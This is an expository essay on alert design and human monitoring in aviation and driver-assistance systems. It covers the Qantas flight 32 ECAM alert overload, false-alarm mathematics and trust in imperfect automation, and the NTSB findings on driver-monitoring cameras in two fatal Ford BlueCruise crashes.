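According to the psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, tasks interfere with each other most when they need the same mental resources. The resources for vision are partly separate from those for hearing, those for language from those for spatial judgement, and those for perceiving and thinking from those for responding. A driver can steer while listening to directions because steering relies on vision, spatial judgement and the hands, and listening relies on hearing and language. Reading a message while steering is much harder because both need the eyes.

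A pilot can therefore hear a tone while looking elsewhere, or feel the control column vibrate while listening to the radio. But working out what an alert means takes reasoning and short-term memory, whichever sense it came through, so spreading alerts across the senses does little to help a crew that has six faults to understand. The NTSB cites research suggesting that competing alerts can exceed people's mental resources and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or in the wrong order. In 1996, an FAA team found that on some aircraft the secondary warnings from a major failure could make the original failure hard to identify.

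### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, about four minutes after an Airbus A380 took off from Singapore, a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. Fragments tore through the left wing and damaged about 650 wires. This affected the hydraulics, electrics, fuel system, brakes and flight controls, according to the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). The aircraft's central monitor, called ECAM, displays each fault and the steps for handling it. It first showed an overheating turbine and soon added many other messages. Australian Aviation mentioned reports of more than 50 warnings, and an interview with the captain on the Airplane Geeks Podcast gives a figure of 100 checklists in the air alone.

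The crew had several advantages. There were five pilots in the cockpit, including a relief pilot and two senior captains there for a training check. The autopilot still worked, the aircraft was controllable, and they had plenty of fuel. They asked air traffic control for about 30 minutes to work through the messages, but needed about 50. At one point they kept the fuel system display up for eight minutes while they worked out what was damaged. Some fuel procedures they had already completed came back after a computer reset.

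One message concerned a hydraulic system powered by the two engines on the undamaged side, which made the crew wonder whether ECAM itself was faulty. They checked the engine and hydraulic displays, discussed it for some time and decided to trust the messages. The number and variety of messages had given them reason to doubt the monitor, although Airbus later told the ATSB that every message had reflected a real condition.

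The pilots also missed an alert from the cabin crew, who could see the damaged wing and the leaking fuel. The crew used the emergency call, which lights a lamp and sounds a horn in the cockpit, but the pilots took the horn for another ECAM warning and cancelled it. The ATSB found that this did not make the flight unsafe but delayed potentially important information. The relief pilot learned of the leak when he went into the cabin to look.

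The crew did not carry out every step that ECAM displayed. Some procedures called for moving fuel between tanks, and the pilots decided against further transfers because they could not be sure the fuel system was intact. ECAM could rank the faults, but the pilots had to judge whether the standard response to one fault was safe given the others. They landed 1 hour 45 minutes after the engine failed, and nobody on board was hurt. Two pilots facing a fire or low fuel would probably have had to leave many messages unread.

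### Ranking and suppressing alerts

The US rule on airliner alerts, the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322*, sorts them by how soon the crew must know about a condition and how soon they must act on it. Its current version took effect in January 2011.

| Rank | Crew must be aware | Crew must respond | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Afterwards | Amber or yellow |
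| Advisory | Yes, but not at once | Possibly, afterwards | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses. The crew must be able to acknowledge and silence them, unless an alert has to be continuous. The crew must also be able to understand alerts when several appear together. That last requirement already applied to new designs when Boeing developed the 737 MAX.

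The FAA's accompanying guidance, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), puts the most urgent warnings first, such as those about nearby ground. The crew should normally hear one alert at a time, although a more urgent one may interrupt it. If one failure causes several others, the system can combine their alerts into a single higher-level one. This would have been the most useful measure for the 737 MAX crews, since it replaces a list of symptoms with a cause. However, it works only if designers have foreseen the combination of failures, and few would have foreseen the damage to the Qantas A380.

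ECAM uses a similar ranking to display the most important procedure first and to interrupt a procedure if a more important fault appears. It also divides each flight into 12 phases and holds back many alerts during take-off and the initial climb, when a minor fault could distract the pilots from flying. The FAA recommends suppressing an alert when responding to it would be more dangerous than not seeing it.

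Suppression depends on the computer identifying the situation correctly. After Qantas 32 landed, one of the other engines would not shut down and ran for about three more hours. ECAM's last phase ends five minutes after the last engine stops. Because this engine was still running, the aircraft did not reach that phase at the normal time, and messages that the crew would usually have seen on the ground stayed hidden. The ATSB reports no harm from this, but the logic failed in the kind of unusual event in which hidden information might matter. A long list can also hide information, because its lower entries are off the screen.

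The FAA's safeguards are mostly meant to make suppression visible. If a pilot suppresses an alert, the display must clearly show that it is suppressed, and a pilot who clears a message while the fault persists should be able to recall it. The manufacturer should show through analysis and tests that delaying or withholding an alert does not reduce safety. A control for suppressing a malfunctioning alert must also not be so easy to reach that pilots operate it out of habit. Pilots can acknowledge ordinary alerts out of habit too, as the cancelled cabin call shows. A crew that has silenced 20 alerts in a row can easily silence a new one without taking in what it is.

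### Why most alerts about rare hazards are false

Like the watchers in Mackworth's clock test, a monitor works from uncertain evidence, so its designer sets a threshold above which it gives an alert. The hit rate *h* is the share of hazards that trigger an alert, and the false alarm rate *f* is the share of safe periods that do. If a share *p* of all periods contain a hazard, the positive predictive value (PPV), or share of alerts that are true, is

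$$PPV = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 10,000 minutes, and a monitor detects 99% of hazards but also gives a false alarm in 1% of safe minutes. In a million minutes, it detects 99 of the 100 hazards and gives 9,999 false alarms in the 999,900 safe minutes. Only 99 of its 10,098 alerts, about 1%, are true. For half its alerts to be true while it still detects 99% of hazards, it would need to give a false alarm in only about 1 of every 10,000 safe minutes.

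The original monitor works all the time, so someone who drives an hour a day would get a false alarm about every 100 minutes of driving and a true alert about once in five and a half months. If the monitor worked for only one minute in every hour, a false alarm would come about every three months.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more hazards. The table assumes that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve in both safe and hazardous minutes, and it varies only the threshold.

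| False alarms per 10,000 minutes | Hazards detected | Alerts that are true |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 94% | 9% |
| 1 | 82% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 87% |

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba applied this reasoning to cars in *Alarm effectiveness in driver-centred collision-warning systems* (1997). Collisions are so rare that most alerts will be false, even with a very sensitive detector. They argued that designers setting the alert threshold should therefore consider the probability that an alert is true, as well as the hit and false alarm rates that engineers normally report.

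A designer can improve on the table without a better sensor in two ways. The first is to run the monitor only when hazards are more common. If 1 minute in 100 is hazardous in those conditions, half the alerts are true, even at the original 1% false alarm rate. The second is to require two monitors to agree before giving an alert. Two of the original monitors have a combined hit rate of 98% and a combined false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, so again about half the alerts are true.

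As with backup aids, requiring agreement helps this much only if the monitors fail independently. Confirmation also takes time. In the 2018 Tempe crash, Uber's software delayed hard braking for one second to guard against false alarms.

### What false alarms do to trust

According to FAA guidance, frequent false alerts add to the crew's workload, reduce their confidence in the system and may lead them to ignore a real alert. Some loss of confidence is reasonable, since a driver who knows that 99 alerts in 100 are false would be foolish to brake hard at each one. But the driver should still look up every time, because looking up takes a second and a missed hazard can be fatal. Too many false alerts may lead the driver to stop looking up.

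Some false alarms do more damage than others. A false collision warning may sound because the car ahead is braking to turn off, in which case the driver can see why, or it may sound on an empty road. Lees and Lee compared the two kinds in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems* (2007). Alarms with no apparent cause reduced drivers' trust and willingness to respond, while unnecessary but understandable alarms encouraged both. Counting the two kinds together could therefore be a poor way to predict whether drivers will respond.

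In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies and found that an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than none. Reliability affected performance more when people were busy, apparently because they kept depending on a poor aid to save effort for their other work. Wickens and Colcombe likewise note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) that people may keep depending on an aid less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it.

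A later experiment fits this pattern. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The 85% and 96% aids made people better at detecting signals, but the 60% aid did not. The researchers also note that people in recent studies had performed well below the best they could have achieved with their aids.

The 70% figure is easy to misapply to a car or an aircraft. Reliability in these studies is the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, and laboratory signals are usually frequent. The monitor in the example above is 99% reliable by this measure because it correctly stays silent in nearly every safe minute, yet 99 of every 100 alerts are false. It is well above the 70% threshold, but users could still learn to ignore it. For rare hazards, designers need to know how people respond at different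 positive predictive values, which can't be learned from the 70% figure.

### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on a monitor. Compliance means responding when it gives an alert, and reliance means attending to other things while it is silent. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, while misses should mainly reduce reliance, because someone who knows the monitor misses hazards has to keep checking. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) studied this by recording where people looked.

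Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether compliance and reliance are independent in *On the independence of compliance and reliance* (2007). Thirty-two students did a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a system. An aid prone to false alarms harmed their overall performance more than one prone to misses. It also reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses appeared to reduce only reliance. False alarms may damage confidence in the whole system because they interrupt people, who can easily overlook a miss.

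Wickens and Colcombe, by contrast, concluded that missed conflicts between aircraft were harmful enough to justify a fairly high false alarm rate. In their study, student pilots did a task similar to flying while an alert helped them watch for these conflicts. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with it less but did better at the flying task.

Evidence from real work is also less worrying than the laboratory results. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues analysed 495 alerts warning US controllers that two aircraft might come too close. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. They had often redirected an aircraft before the alert.

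The controllers had the job of watching a radar display and could check an alert in a moment. A driver reading an email has none of these advantages. False alarms probably do the most harm when the operator cannot easily check them and has something else to do. More than half of the controllers' alerts were true, a far higher share than for the example monitor, so the study cannot show that people would tolerate 99 false alarms for every true one.

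### Predicting when the automation will fail

A collision warning responds to a hazard on the road. Another kind of monitor is meant to predict when the driving automation is about to get into difficulty, so that the driver has more time to take over. Developers can train this kind of monitor on records of earlier failures, and it does not need a model of how the automation works.

Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues built such a monitor in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State and Camera Information* (2020). They trained it on recordings of test drives in which the automation disengaged, either on its own or because a person intervened. One part of the monitor uses camera images to recognise difficult scenes, such as crowded intersections, several seconds ahead. The other uses data on the car's state to detect abrupt changes, such as sudden braking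 or swerving, just before a failure. Together they predicted failures seven seconds ahead with more than 85% accuracy and a false positive rate of 20%.

Seven seconds matches the lead time in many takeover experiments, but a 20% false positive rate is far too high for a takeover request. Suppose the monitor classifies each 10-second stretch of driving, and 1 stretch in 1,000 leads to a failure, or about one failure every three hours. Even if the monitor caught every failure, it would flag about 200 safe stretches for each real failure, so only 0.5% of its alerts would be true. It would flag about 72 stretches an hour, although neighbouring ones would often merge into a single longer alert. For half the alerts to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall from 20% to about 0.1%.

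Early predictions tend to be less certain, as the two parts of the monitor show. Several seconds ahead, the monitor mostly has evidence that the car is entering a difficult place, and automation copes with most difficult places. Evidence specific to a failure appears when the car starts to behave oddly, which leaves little time for a warning. The training data also depends on human judgement, because safety drivers intervene when they are worried. The monitor therefore partly learns to predict when a careful person would intervene, which may be well before a failure or when no failure would have occurred.

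More lead time can therefore help less than it appears to. With the illustrative takeover times used earlier, which had a median of 2.5 seconds, 64% of drivers act within 3 seconds and 98% within 7. If an alert that gave drivers 7 seconds were false so often that they took twice as long to respond, only 75% would act in time. The doubling is invented, but a manufacturer would miss this loss if it measured takeover times with perfectly reliable alerts, as most experiments do.

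An uncertain prediction is more useful if the car can respond without inconveniencing the driver much. The car could slow down slightly, leave a larger gap or pause a film on its screen, and save the takeover request for when the evidence is stronger. A mistaken prediction would then delay the trip by a few seconds. Even small delays add up if they happen dozens of times an hour, and drivers who notice that the car often slows down for nothing may start overriding it.

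### Do explanations help?

Designers could have the system explain alerts that operators distrust or do not understand. But reading or hearing an explanation takes time and uses the same mental resources as working out what to do.

Koo and colleagues tested this with 64 people in a driving simulator (*Why did my car just do that?*, 2015). Just before the car braked automatically, a voice told some drivers what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some both. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better and liked the message more. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings, so drivers might well switch the messages off if they could.

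The reason may have been more useful because it directed attention to the road. A driver can feel the car braking but may not have seen the obstacle. This suggests that a good explanation gives the operator information that they need for their next decision and cannot perceive themselves. "Sensor confidence low" is also a reason, but it doesn't help the driver know what to look for.

Showing people more information does not always increase their workload. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues had people direct several unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent. The agent recommended two plans for each mission, but its first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions because it lacked some outside information. When the display showed more of the agent's reasoning and uncertainty, people made better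 choices without taking longer or having a higher workload. However, a driver with three seconds to avoid a lorry has no time to compare options in this way.

The FAA's recent work on automatic take-off concerns decisions nearly as urgent. *Human Factors and Safety Considerations for Automatic Takeoff Capabilities and Operations* (Fercho and Newton, 2026) reviews 14 studies from 1999 to 2023 on small aircraft that can take off by themselves while the pilot supervises. If something goes wrong at high speed on the runway, the pilot must quickly choose between stopping and continuing. Current prototypes rely on the pilot to stop the aircraft, for example by closing the throttles.

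The review found that pilots decided faster when the message gave a command ("CONTINUE" or "REJECT") than when it only named the fault ("Engine Failure"). The benefit depended on the display also showing the reason for the command as events unfolded. A command saves the pilot from working out what the fault implies, which is the slowest step in several of the response times reported earlier. Without a reason, a pilot whose engine sounds normal may hesitate over "REJECT", and has no way to recognise a wrong command. The review added no new trial, and it calls for research under a wider range of conditions.

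The best arrangement may therefore be a short command with the reason beside it, which the operator can read if there is time. Commands also make the system's mistakes more dangerous. After a false "Engine Failure" message, the pilot still decides what to do, but a pilot who trusts a false "REJECT" could brake too late to stop on the runway, so a command needs a higher positive predictive value than an informative message does.

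### Showing how certain the monitor is

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, although the monitor behind it usually has a finer estimate of how likely the hazard is. A likelihood alarm shows some of that detail, for example with an amber light for a possible hazard, and a red light with a tone for a probable one. The FAA's ranks instead reflect how urgent a condition is, and an engine fire is urgent even when the evidence for it is weak.

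A likelihood alarm on the example monitor could use the 1-in-10,000 threshold for a red alert and the original 1-in-100 threshold for an amber one. About 45% of red alerts would be true, which is often enough to keep a driver's attention. But only about 1 in 600 amber alerts would be true, because nearly all the false alarms would be amber. About one hazard in six would produce only an amber alert, which drivers would have good reason to ignore. This design keeps the red alert credible but does little about those hazards unless something other than the driver responds to them.

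Wiczorek and Manzey found in *Supporting attention allocation in multitask environments* (2014) that people doing two tasks at once trusted a likelihood alarm more than an ordinary one, complied with it more and did better at both tasks. When people could check alerts against the underlying data, checking worsened performance on the other task for those with the ordinary alarm but not for those with the likelihood alarm. The likelihood alarm users seem to have used the alarm's likelihood levels to decide which alerts were worth checking.

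Wickens and Colcombe, however, found no advantage in three levels of alert over two. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment in which an aid gave a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty. The aid was good enough to be right about 93% of the time with balanced errors, but people used it poorly. They performed close to the least efficient model the researchers tested them against, and well below pairs of human collaborators. They gave the aid's advice too little weight, even though they could see how certain it was. Two or three levels that each call for a different action may be easier to use than a number that operators have to combine with their own judgement.

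Cars can also continuously display how certain the automation is, before there is any alert. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues tested this with 59 drivers in a simulator (*Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, 2013). Drivers who saw the display trusted the automation less and took over faster when they needed to, but they also spent less time looking at the road. That trade-off could be worthwhile at Level 3, where the display would help drivers judge when to look up. At Level 2, drivers would be watching the display when they should be watching the road, which would be a problem whenever the display showed high certainty but the automation was wrong.

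## Can a camera tell whether a driver or pilot is ready to act?

A warning about the road only helps if someone in the car can respond to it, so a Level 2 car also needs a way to check on its driver. A camera can measure where the driver's head and eyes are pointing and whether the eyes are open. Readiness also requires that the driver has taken in the scene, expects that the car may fail to handle it, and is awake and sober enough to act. In the two fatal Mach-E crashes of 2024, Ford's driver monitoring system rated both drivers as attentive for the last five seconds, but neither braked or steered.

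### From steering torque to gaze

Carmakers first checked drivers through the steering wheel. A sensor measures the twisting force, or torque, that the driver applies, and the car issues an alert if the sensor detects none for a set time. In BlueCruise's hands-required mode, for example, the first visual alert comes after 15 seconds.

Steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of attention. A driver can watch the road with a hand resting too lightly for the sensor to detect, or tug the wheel now and then while reading. Before a Tesla crashed in Williston, Florida, in 2016, its driver had used Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, for 37 minutes of the trip. According to the NTSB, the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The agency later urged six carmakers that relied on torque alone to find a better method, and it considers one carmaker's response unacceptable.

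A camera provides more direct evidence. In the Mach-E, software estimates where the driver is looking from their eyes and head position, then assigns their gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the instrument cluster, the central screen, a side window or a footwell. It counts the driver as attentive only when their gaze is in the windshield zone, and a timer starts when their gaze leaves it.

After five seconds the car issues its first alert. A driver who is looking at the instrument cluster gets only a visual message there, followed by a chime three seconds later if the message has no effect. A driver looking anywhere else gets the message and the chime together. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to walking pace or to a stop. But the timer resets if the system detects the driver looking at the windshield for as little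 as 0.2 seconds.

A camera that tracked only head position would miss many distractions. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating organisation, scores new cars using its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), which distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver turns the head, from "lizard" movements, in which mostly the eyes move. A system that loses track of the eyes can still detect owl movements but not lizard movements. To score points, a system must work for drivers aged 16 to 80, for all skin tones, and from bright daylight to near darkness. It need not work through very dark sunglasses, but it must then tell the driver within ten seconds that it isn't working.

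### San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving his Ford Mustang Mach-E home to Houston on Interstate 10, in hands-free mode at about 75 mph, when it hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in his lane. The road was straight and lit, and he could have seen the Honda from 1,300 feet away, about 12 seconds before reaching it. He had bought the Mach-E new and had driven it more than 11,000 miles, and police found no sign that he was intoxicated. He was following directions to a charging station on the central screen, and he told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

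The car had issued distraction alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after the driver had looked away for at least five seconds. The driver monitoring system also recorded his gaze five times a second during the last five seconds before the crash. The times in the first column are calculated from the durations the NTSB lists.

| Seconds before impact | Driver looking at | Duration |
|---|---|---:|
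| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five, in three glances, and each glance reset the timer. The timer never passed 1.6 seconds, so no alert was due. The system rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

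Stopping from that speed takes about 80 metres, so he had to start braking at least 2.4 seconds before impact. Only the first of the three glances came before that point. To avoid the crash by braking alone, he would have had to recognise a stationary car in 0.4 seconds and react within the next 0.8.

A 0.2-second look at the road is enough to satisfy Ford's timer, but laboratory work suggests that it is too short for most people to detect a hazard reliably. In a 2019 study by Wolfe and colleagues that the NTSB cites, younger people watching short clips of road scenes needed about 0.25 seconds to detect a hazard with 80% accuracy, and older people needed about 0.45 seconds. Half of the clips contained a hazard, so the viewers were expecting one. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put hazards in only 1% of scenes, people missed 57% of them, even though the hazards were sudden and obvious.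 A driver on a quiet motorway has even less reason to expect a hazard.

The NTSB blamed the crash on distraction, which it traced to overreliance on the automation. The Honda driver's drinking may also have contributed. His blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas standard for presuming intoxication, which may be why he had stopped in the middle of a motorway.

### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving through a work zone on Interstate 95 in hands-free mode. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The woman's car issued a distraction alert 26 seconds before the crash, and within 3 seconds the system recorded her eyes back on the road. Throughout the last 5 seconds, it recorded her gaze on the windshield and rated her attentive with high confidence.

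A single camera image, taken 2 seconds before impact, suggests otherwise. It shows her sitting upright with her eyes open, her forearms on the steering wheel, and a dark, rectangular object in her left hand at the top of the wheel. The NTSB describes phone use only as likely, because her phone records show no call or text at that moment and investigators could not examine the phone itself.

Investigators tested whether the system could have missed a phone by putting another driver in the same position in another Mach-E. He looked at a phone held above the wheel, first upright and then sideways. Both times, the system classified his gaze as on the windshield. When he looked at the dashboard just below the windshield, it classified his gaze correctly.

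The tracker was therefore working as Ford designed it. It estimates the direction a person is looking but not the distance, and a phone on top of the wheel lies in almost the same direction as the road. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot see an object beyond the top of the wheel. In principle, a tracker could estimate distance from the angle between the two eyes, but it would have to measure that angle reliably in the dark and through glasses. The eyes turn inwards by about 6 degrees in total to focus on something 60 centimetres away. A second camera that can see the driver's hands may be a simpler solution.

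Alcohol probably contributed to the crash, as well as the phone. A hospital test three and a half hours later found 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of serum, the liquid part of the blood. Whole blood contains less, so the NTSB divided by 1.2, then added back the alcohol her body would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 grams per decilitre per hour. This put her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 when she crashed, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. The estimate assumes she had absorbed all the alcohol by then. Cannabis may have impaired her further.

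Speed also affected how long the driver had to react. Because of a curve and a crest, nobody in her lane could see the Elantra from more than about 524 feet away. A car at 71 mph covers that distance in 5 seconds, and the driver has to start braking hard within the first 2.7 to stop in time. At the posted limit of 45 mph, the driver has about 6.5 seconds to react. Both times are for a clear view, but another car swerved out of the lane shortly before the crash and may have been hiding the Elantra. BlueCruise can be combined with a cruise control that follows speed limits, but Ford does not require this, and even that cruise control would have let her set a speed of 65 mph in the work zone.

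The driver monitoring system could not have detected that she was drunk, because Ford designed it to detect only distraction. The Mach-E has a separate drowsiness feature, but it relies on variations in the driver's steering, so it cannot work while the car is steering itself.

### Ford's response

Ford told CarPro (*NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*, 2026) that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that the system was comparable to those of many other carmakers. It called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents" and promised to consider the recommendations seriously.

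The first statement is true in a narrow sense, since everything seems to have worked as Ford intended, but the NTSB criticized the design itself. The remark about alcohol fits Philadelphia much better than San Antonio, where the impaired driver was in the stationary car. Ford's comparison with its competitors has some support, because the NTSB considers a camera combined with torque sensing better than torque sensing alone, and it noted that other carmakers' systems have had serious problems with inattentive drivers.

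In letters dated 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to make three changes to driver monitoring in new vehicles. The system should add up short distractions over a longer period, detect whether the driver is looking at the road or at an object in front of it, and time its alerts to minimise how long drivers look away. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, can order a recall. NHTSA upgraded its own investigation of Ford's BlueCruise to an engineering analysis in January 2025, according to CBT News.

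### The San Antonio glances under Euro NCAP's rule

Euro NCAP tests for two kinds of distraction. A "long distraction" is a single look away from the road that lasts 3 to 4 seconds. A "short distraction" is a series of glances away that add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and it ends only when the driver looks at the road long enough to take in the situation fully. The NTSB gives this time as 2 seconds.

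Suppose a driver keeps repeating the San Antonio pattern, looking away from the road for 4 of every 5 seconds. Ford's timer never passes 1.6 seconds, so it would never trigger an alert. Under Euro NCAP's rule, the total time looking away reaches 10 seconds after about 12.4 seconds of driving, and the car must issue an alert.

The actual crash is harder to judge because the result depends on what the driver did before the last 5 seconds. In those 5 seconds he looked away for 4 seconds in total and never for more than 1.6 at a time, which alone would not trigger either of Euro NCAP's tests. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but this includes all of the long glance that led to the alert 29 seconds before impact, and most of that glance fell outside the 30 seconds. Counting only the time inside the 30 seconds, the recorded glances add up to about 10 to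 13 seconds.

Nobody knows whether he also looked at the road for 2 seconds, which would have reset the count.

| Last look at the road of 2 seconds or more | When the total would have reached 10 seconds |
|---|---|
| Before both long glances | At least 8 s before impact |
| Between the two long glances | Between 6 s before impact and never |
| After the second alert | Never |

In the first case, Euro NCAP's rule would have required an alert at about the time Ford's car gave one. Ford's rule then cleared the record at the driver's next glance at the road. His 0.4-second glances would not have cleared it under Euro NCAP's rule, so the car could have kept treating him as distracted until the crash. In the third case, the stricter rule would have made no difference in those final seconds.

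Euro NCAP's limit for a single long look away from the road might have helped more. The alert 8 seconds before the crash came after the driver had looked away for at least 5 seconds, so a limit of 3 to 4 seconds would have triggered it at least 1 or 2 seconds earlier. The Ford driver would still have had to look up properly and keep watching the road. The evidence supports the NTSB's view that Ford's rule is too lenient, but it doesn't show that Euro NCAP's rule would have saved the Honda driver.

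Euro NCAP's rule also has gaps. If a car both warns a distracted driver and makes its collision systems more sensitive, the rule lets the carmaker turn off further distraction warnings for the rest of the trip once the driver has acknowledged the first. The extra sensitivity must trigger a collision warning or emergency braking at least 0.2 seconds earlier, or about 7 metres at the speed of the San Antonio crash. Euro NCAP also tests for a phone held in front of the windshield but excludes the central part of the driver's view, so a car could earn full points for detecting phones and still miss one held where the Philadelphia driver probably held hers.

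### What regulators and rating bodies require

Euro NCAP's rule is voluntary, but a carmaker that ignores it loses points towards a safety rating that buyers look at. European Union law is less demanding, but it has required a distraction warning in new models since July 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, whether the driver or the car is steering. Above 50 km/h, the car must warn a driver who looks away, typically down towards a lap or a screen, for more than 3.5 seconds. The San Antonio driver's last glances each lasted less than half that time.

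UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it. The car must monitor whether the driver is still engaged, escalate its alerts if not, and come to a controlled stop if the driver doesn't respond. The regulation requires more of the driver than Regulation 157 does at Level 3, where the driver only has to be available.

The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. The NTSB asked for one in 2020, after a Tesla driver in Mountain View, California, died while a game was running on his phone. NHTSA was supposed to develop the standard with SAE International, but in 2025 it told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest and that NHTSA could do the work alone. NHTSA presented early research results that November. The NTSB has now replaced its 2020 request with a more specific one, asking NHTSA to require the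 same three abilities that the NTSB wants from Ford.

Without a standard, American buyers have to rely on ratings. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, checks how accurately a system tracks the head and eyes, whether it detects a driver holding a phone-sized object, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can defeat it. In its first ratings, in March 2024, it rated 11 of 14 systems as poor and none as good. The magazine Consumer Reports also rates these systems, and the two organisations have disagreed about some vehicles. The NTSB says both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its competitors, although the IIHS still rated it as poor.

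Tesla has strengthened its monitoring of drivers and later moved to relax it. In December 2023 it recalled about two million US cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on the driver. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because crashes had continued. In December 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the latest version of its more advanced system would let drivers text in some traffic conditions. That system was still Level 2, and texting at the wheel is illegal in almost every US state. A federal standard would limit how far carmakers could relax their monitoring through software updates.

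### Drivers who look and still crash

Every rule so far assumes that a driver who looks at the road for long enough will respond to what is there. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption on a track. Participants supervised a car that drove itself very reliably behind another vehicle for about 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a large rubbish bag that the automation would not avoid.

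Many of the drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be between 19% and 39%. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had seen the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it, and realised too late that it wouldn't.

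The test track may have exaggerated the effect. Participants may trust the organisers not to let them hit anything, and a sudden failure after half an hour of flawless driving is a severe test. But owners may expect even more of the car after months without a failure. The drivers in these experiments would have passed any gaze test now in use, including Euro NCAP's.

Drivers still need to look at the road to be ready to act. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, people drove manually and a hazard appeared just after they looked up from a display inside the car. They took 2 seconds on average to respond after glances at the display longer than 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds after glances shorter than 1.1 seconds. They crashed more often after the longer glances and never after the shorter ones. A gaze monitor can therefore identify some drivers who are not ready, but it cannot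 confirm that the others are ready.

This means the errors run in one direction, with unready drivers passing as ready. If the system reports that a driver has been looking at the central screen for four seconds, the car can safely treat the driver as unready. But a driver reported as looking at the windshield may be watching the road, daydreaming, reading a phone, or watching an obstacle and waiting for the car to brake. Ford's "attentive" label covered all of these cases.

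### Do reminders work?

Reminders get drivers to look at the road, at least for a moment. They kept drivers' eyes on the road in the experiments by Victor and colleagues, and the Philadelphia driver looked up within three seconds of her reminder. It is less clear that reminders keep people engaged in driving. The San Antonio driver got two reminders in 21 seconds and went back to the screen within three seconds of the second.

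Drivers also learn what stops the warnings. In a study of everyday driving by Mueller and colleagues (2025), people using a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel got a first warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. People who get warnings that often and keep using the system may be treating them as a routine part of it, like a seat belt chime, because touching the wheel ends the warning and nothing bad has happened.

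Drivers can learn from a fixed timer how long they may look away. Someone who knows the chime comes after five seconds can look up after four. Drivers in the staged-warning experiment seemed to learn something similar when the gap was nine seconds. The NTSB suspects that the Philadelphia driver held her phone where she did to avoid alerts. If so, the earlier alert may have led her to move her phone but not to return her attention to the road.

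Carmakers could make this harder by keeping a longer record of the driver's glances, as Euro NCAP's rule does, or by locking drivers out of the system after repeated alerts. If the monitor is often wrong, both measures can lead to warnings or lockouts for attentive drivers. A driver who checks the mirrors carefully in heavy traffic can easily spend 10 seconds out of 30 looking away from the road ahead. Euro NCAP therefore lets carmakers treat glances at mirrors and instruments differently, and awards points for making the collision systems more sensitive during these glances without warning the driver.

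Euro NCAP asks carmakers to report their systems' hit rate for each driver state, which does not show how many alerts are false. Its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) adds a partial check by having assessors drive each car on the road and allowing them to withhold points if a feature would seriously annoy drivers. This should catch a system that chimes constantly, but probably not one that gives a false alert once a week.

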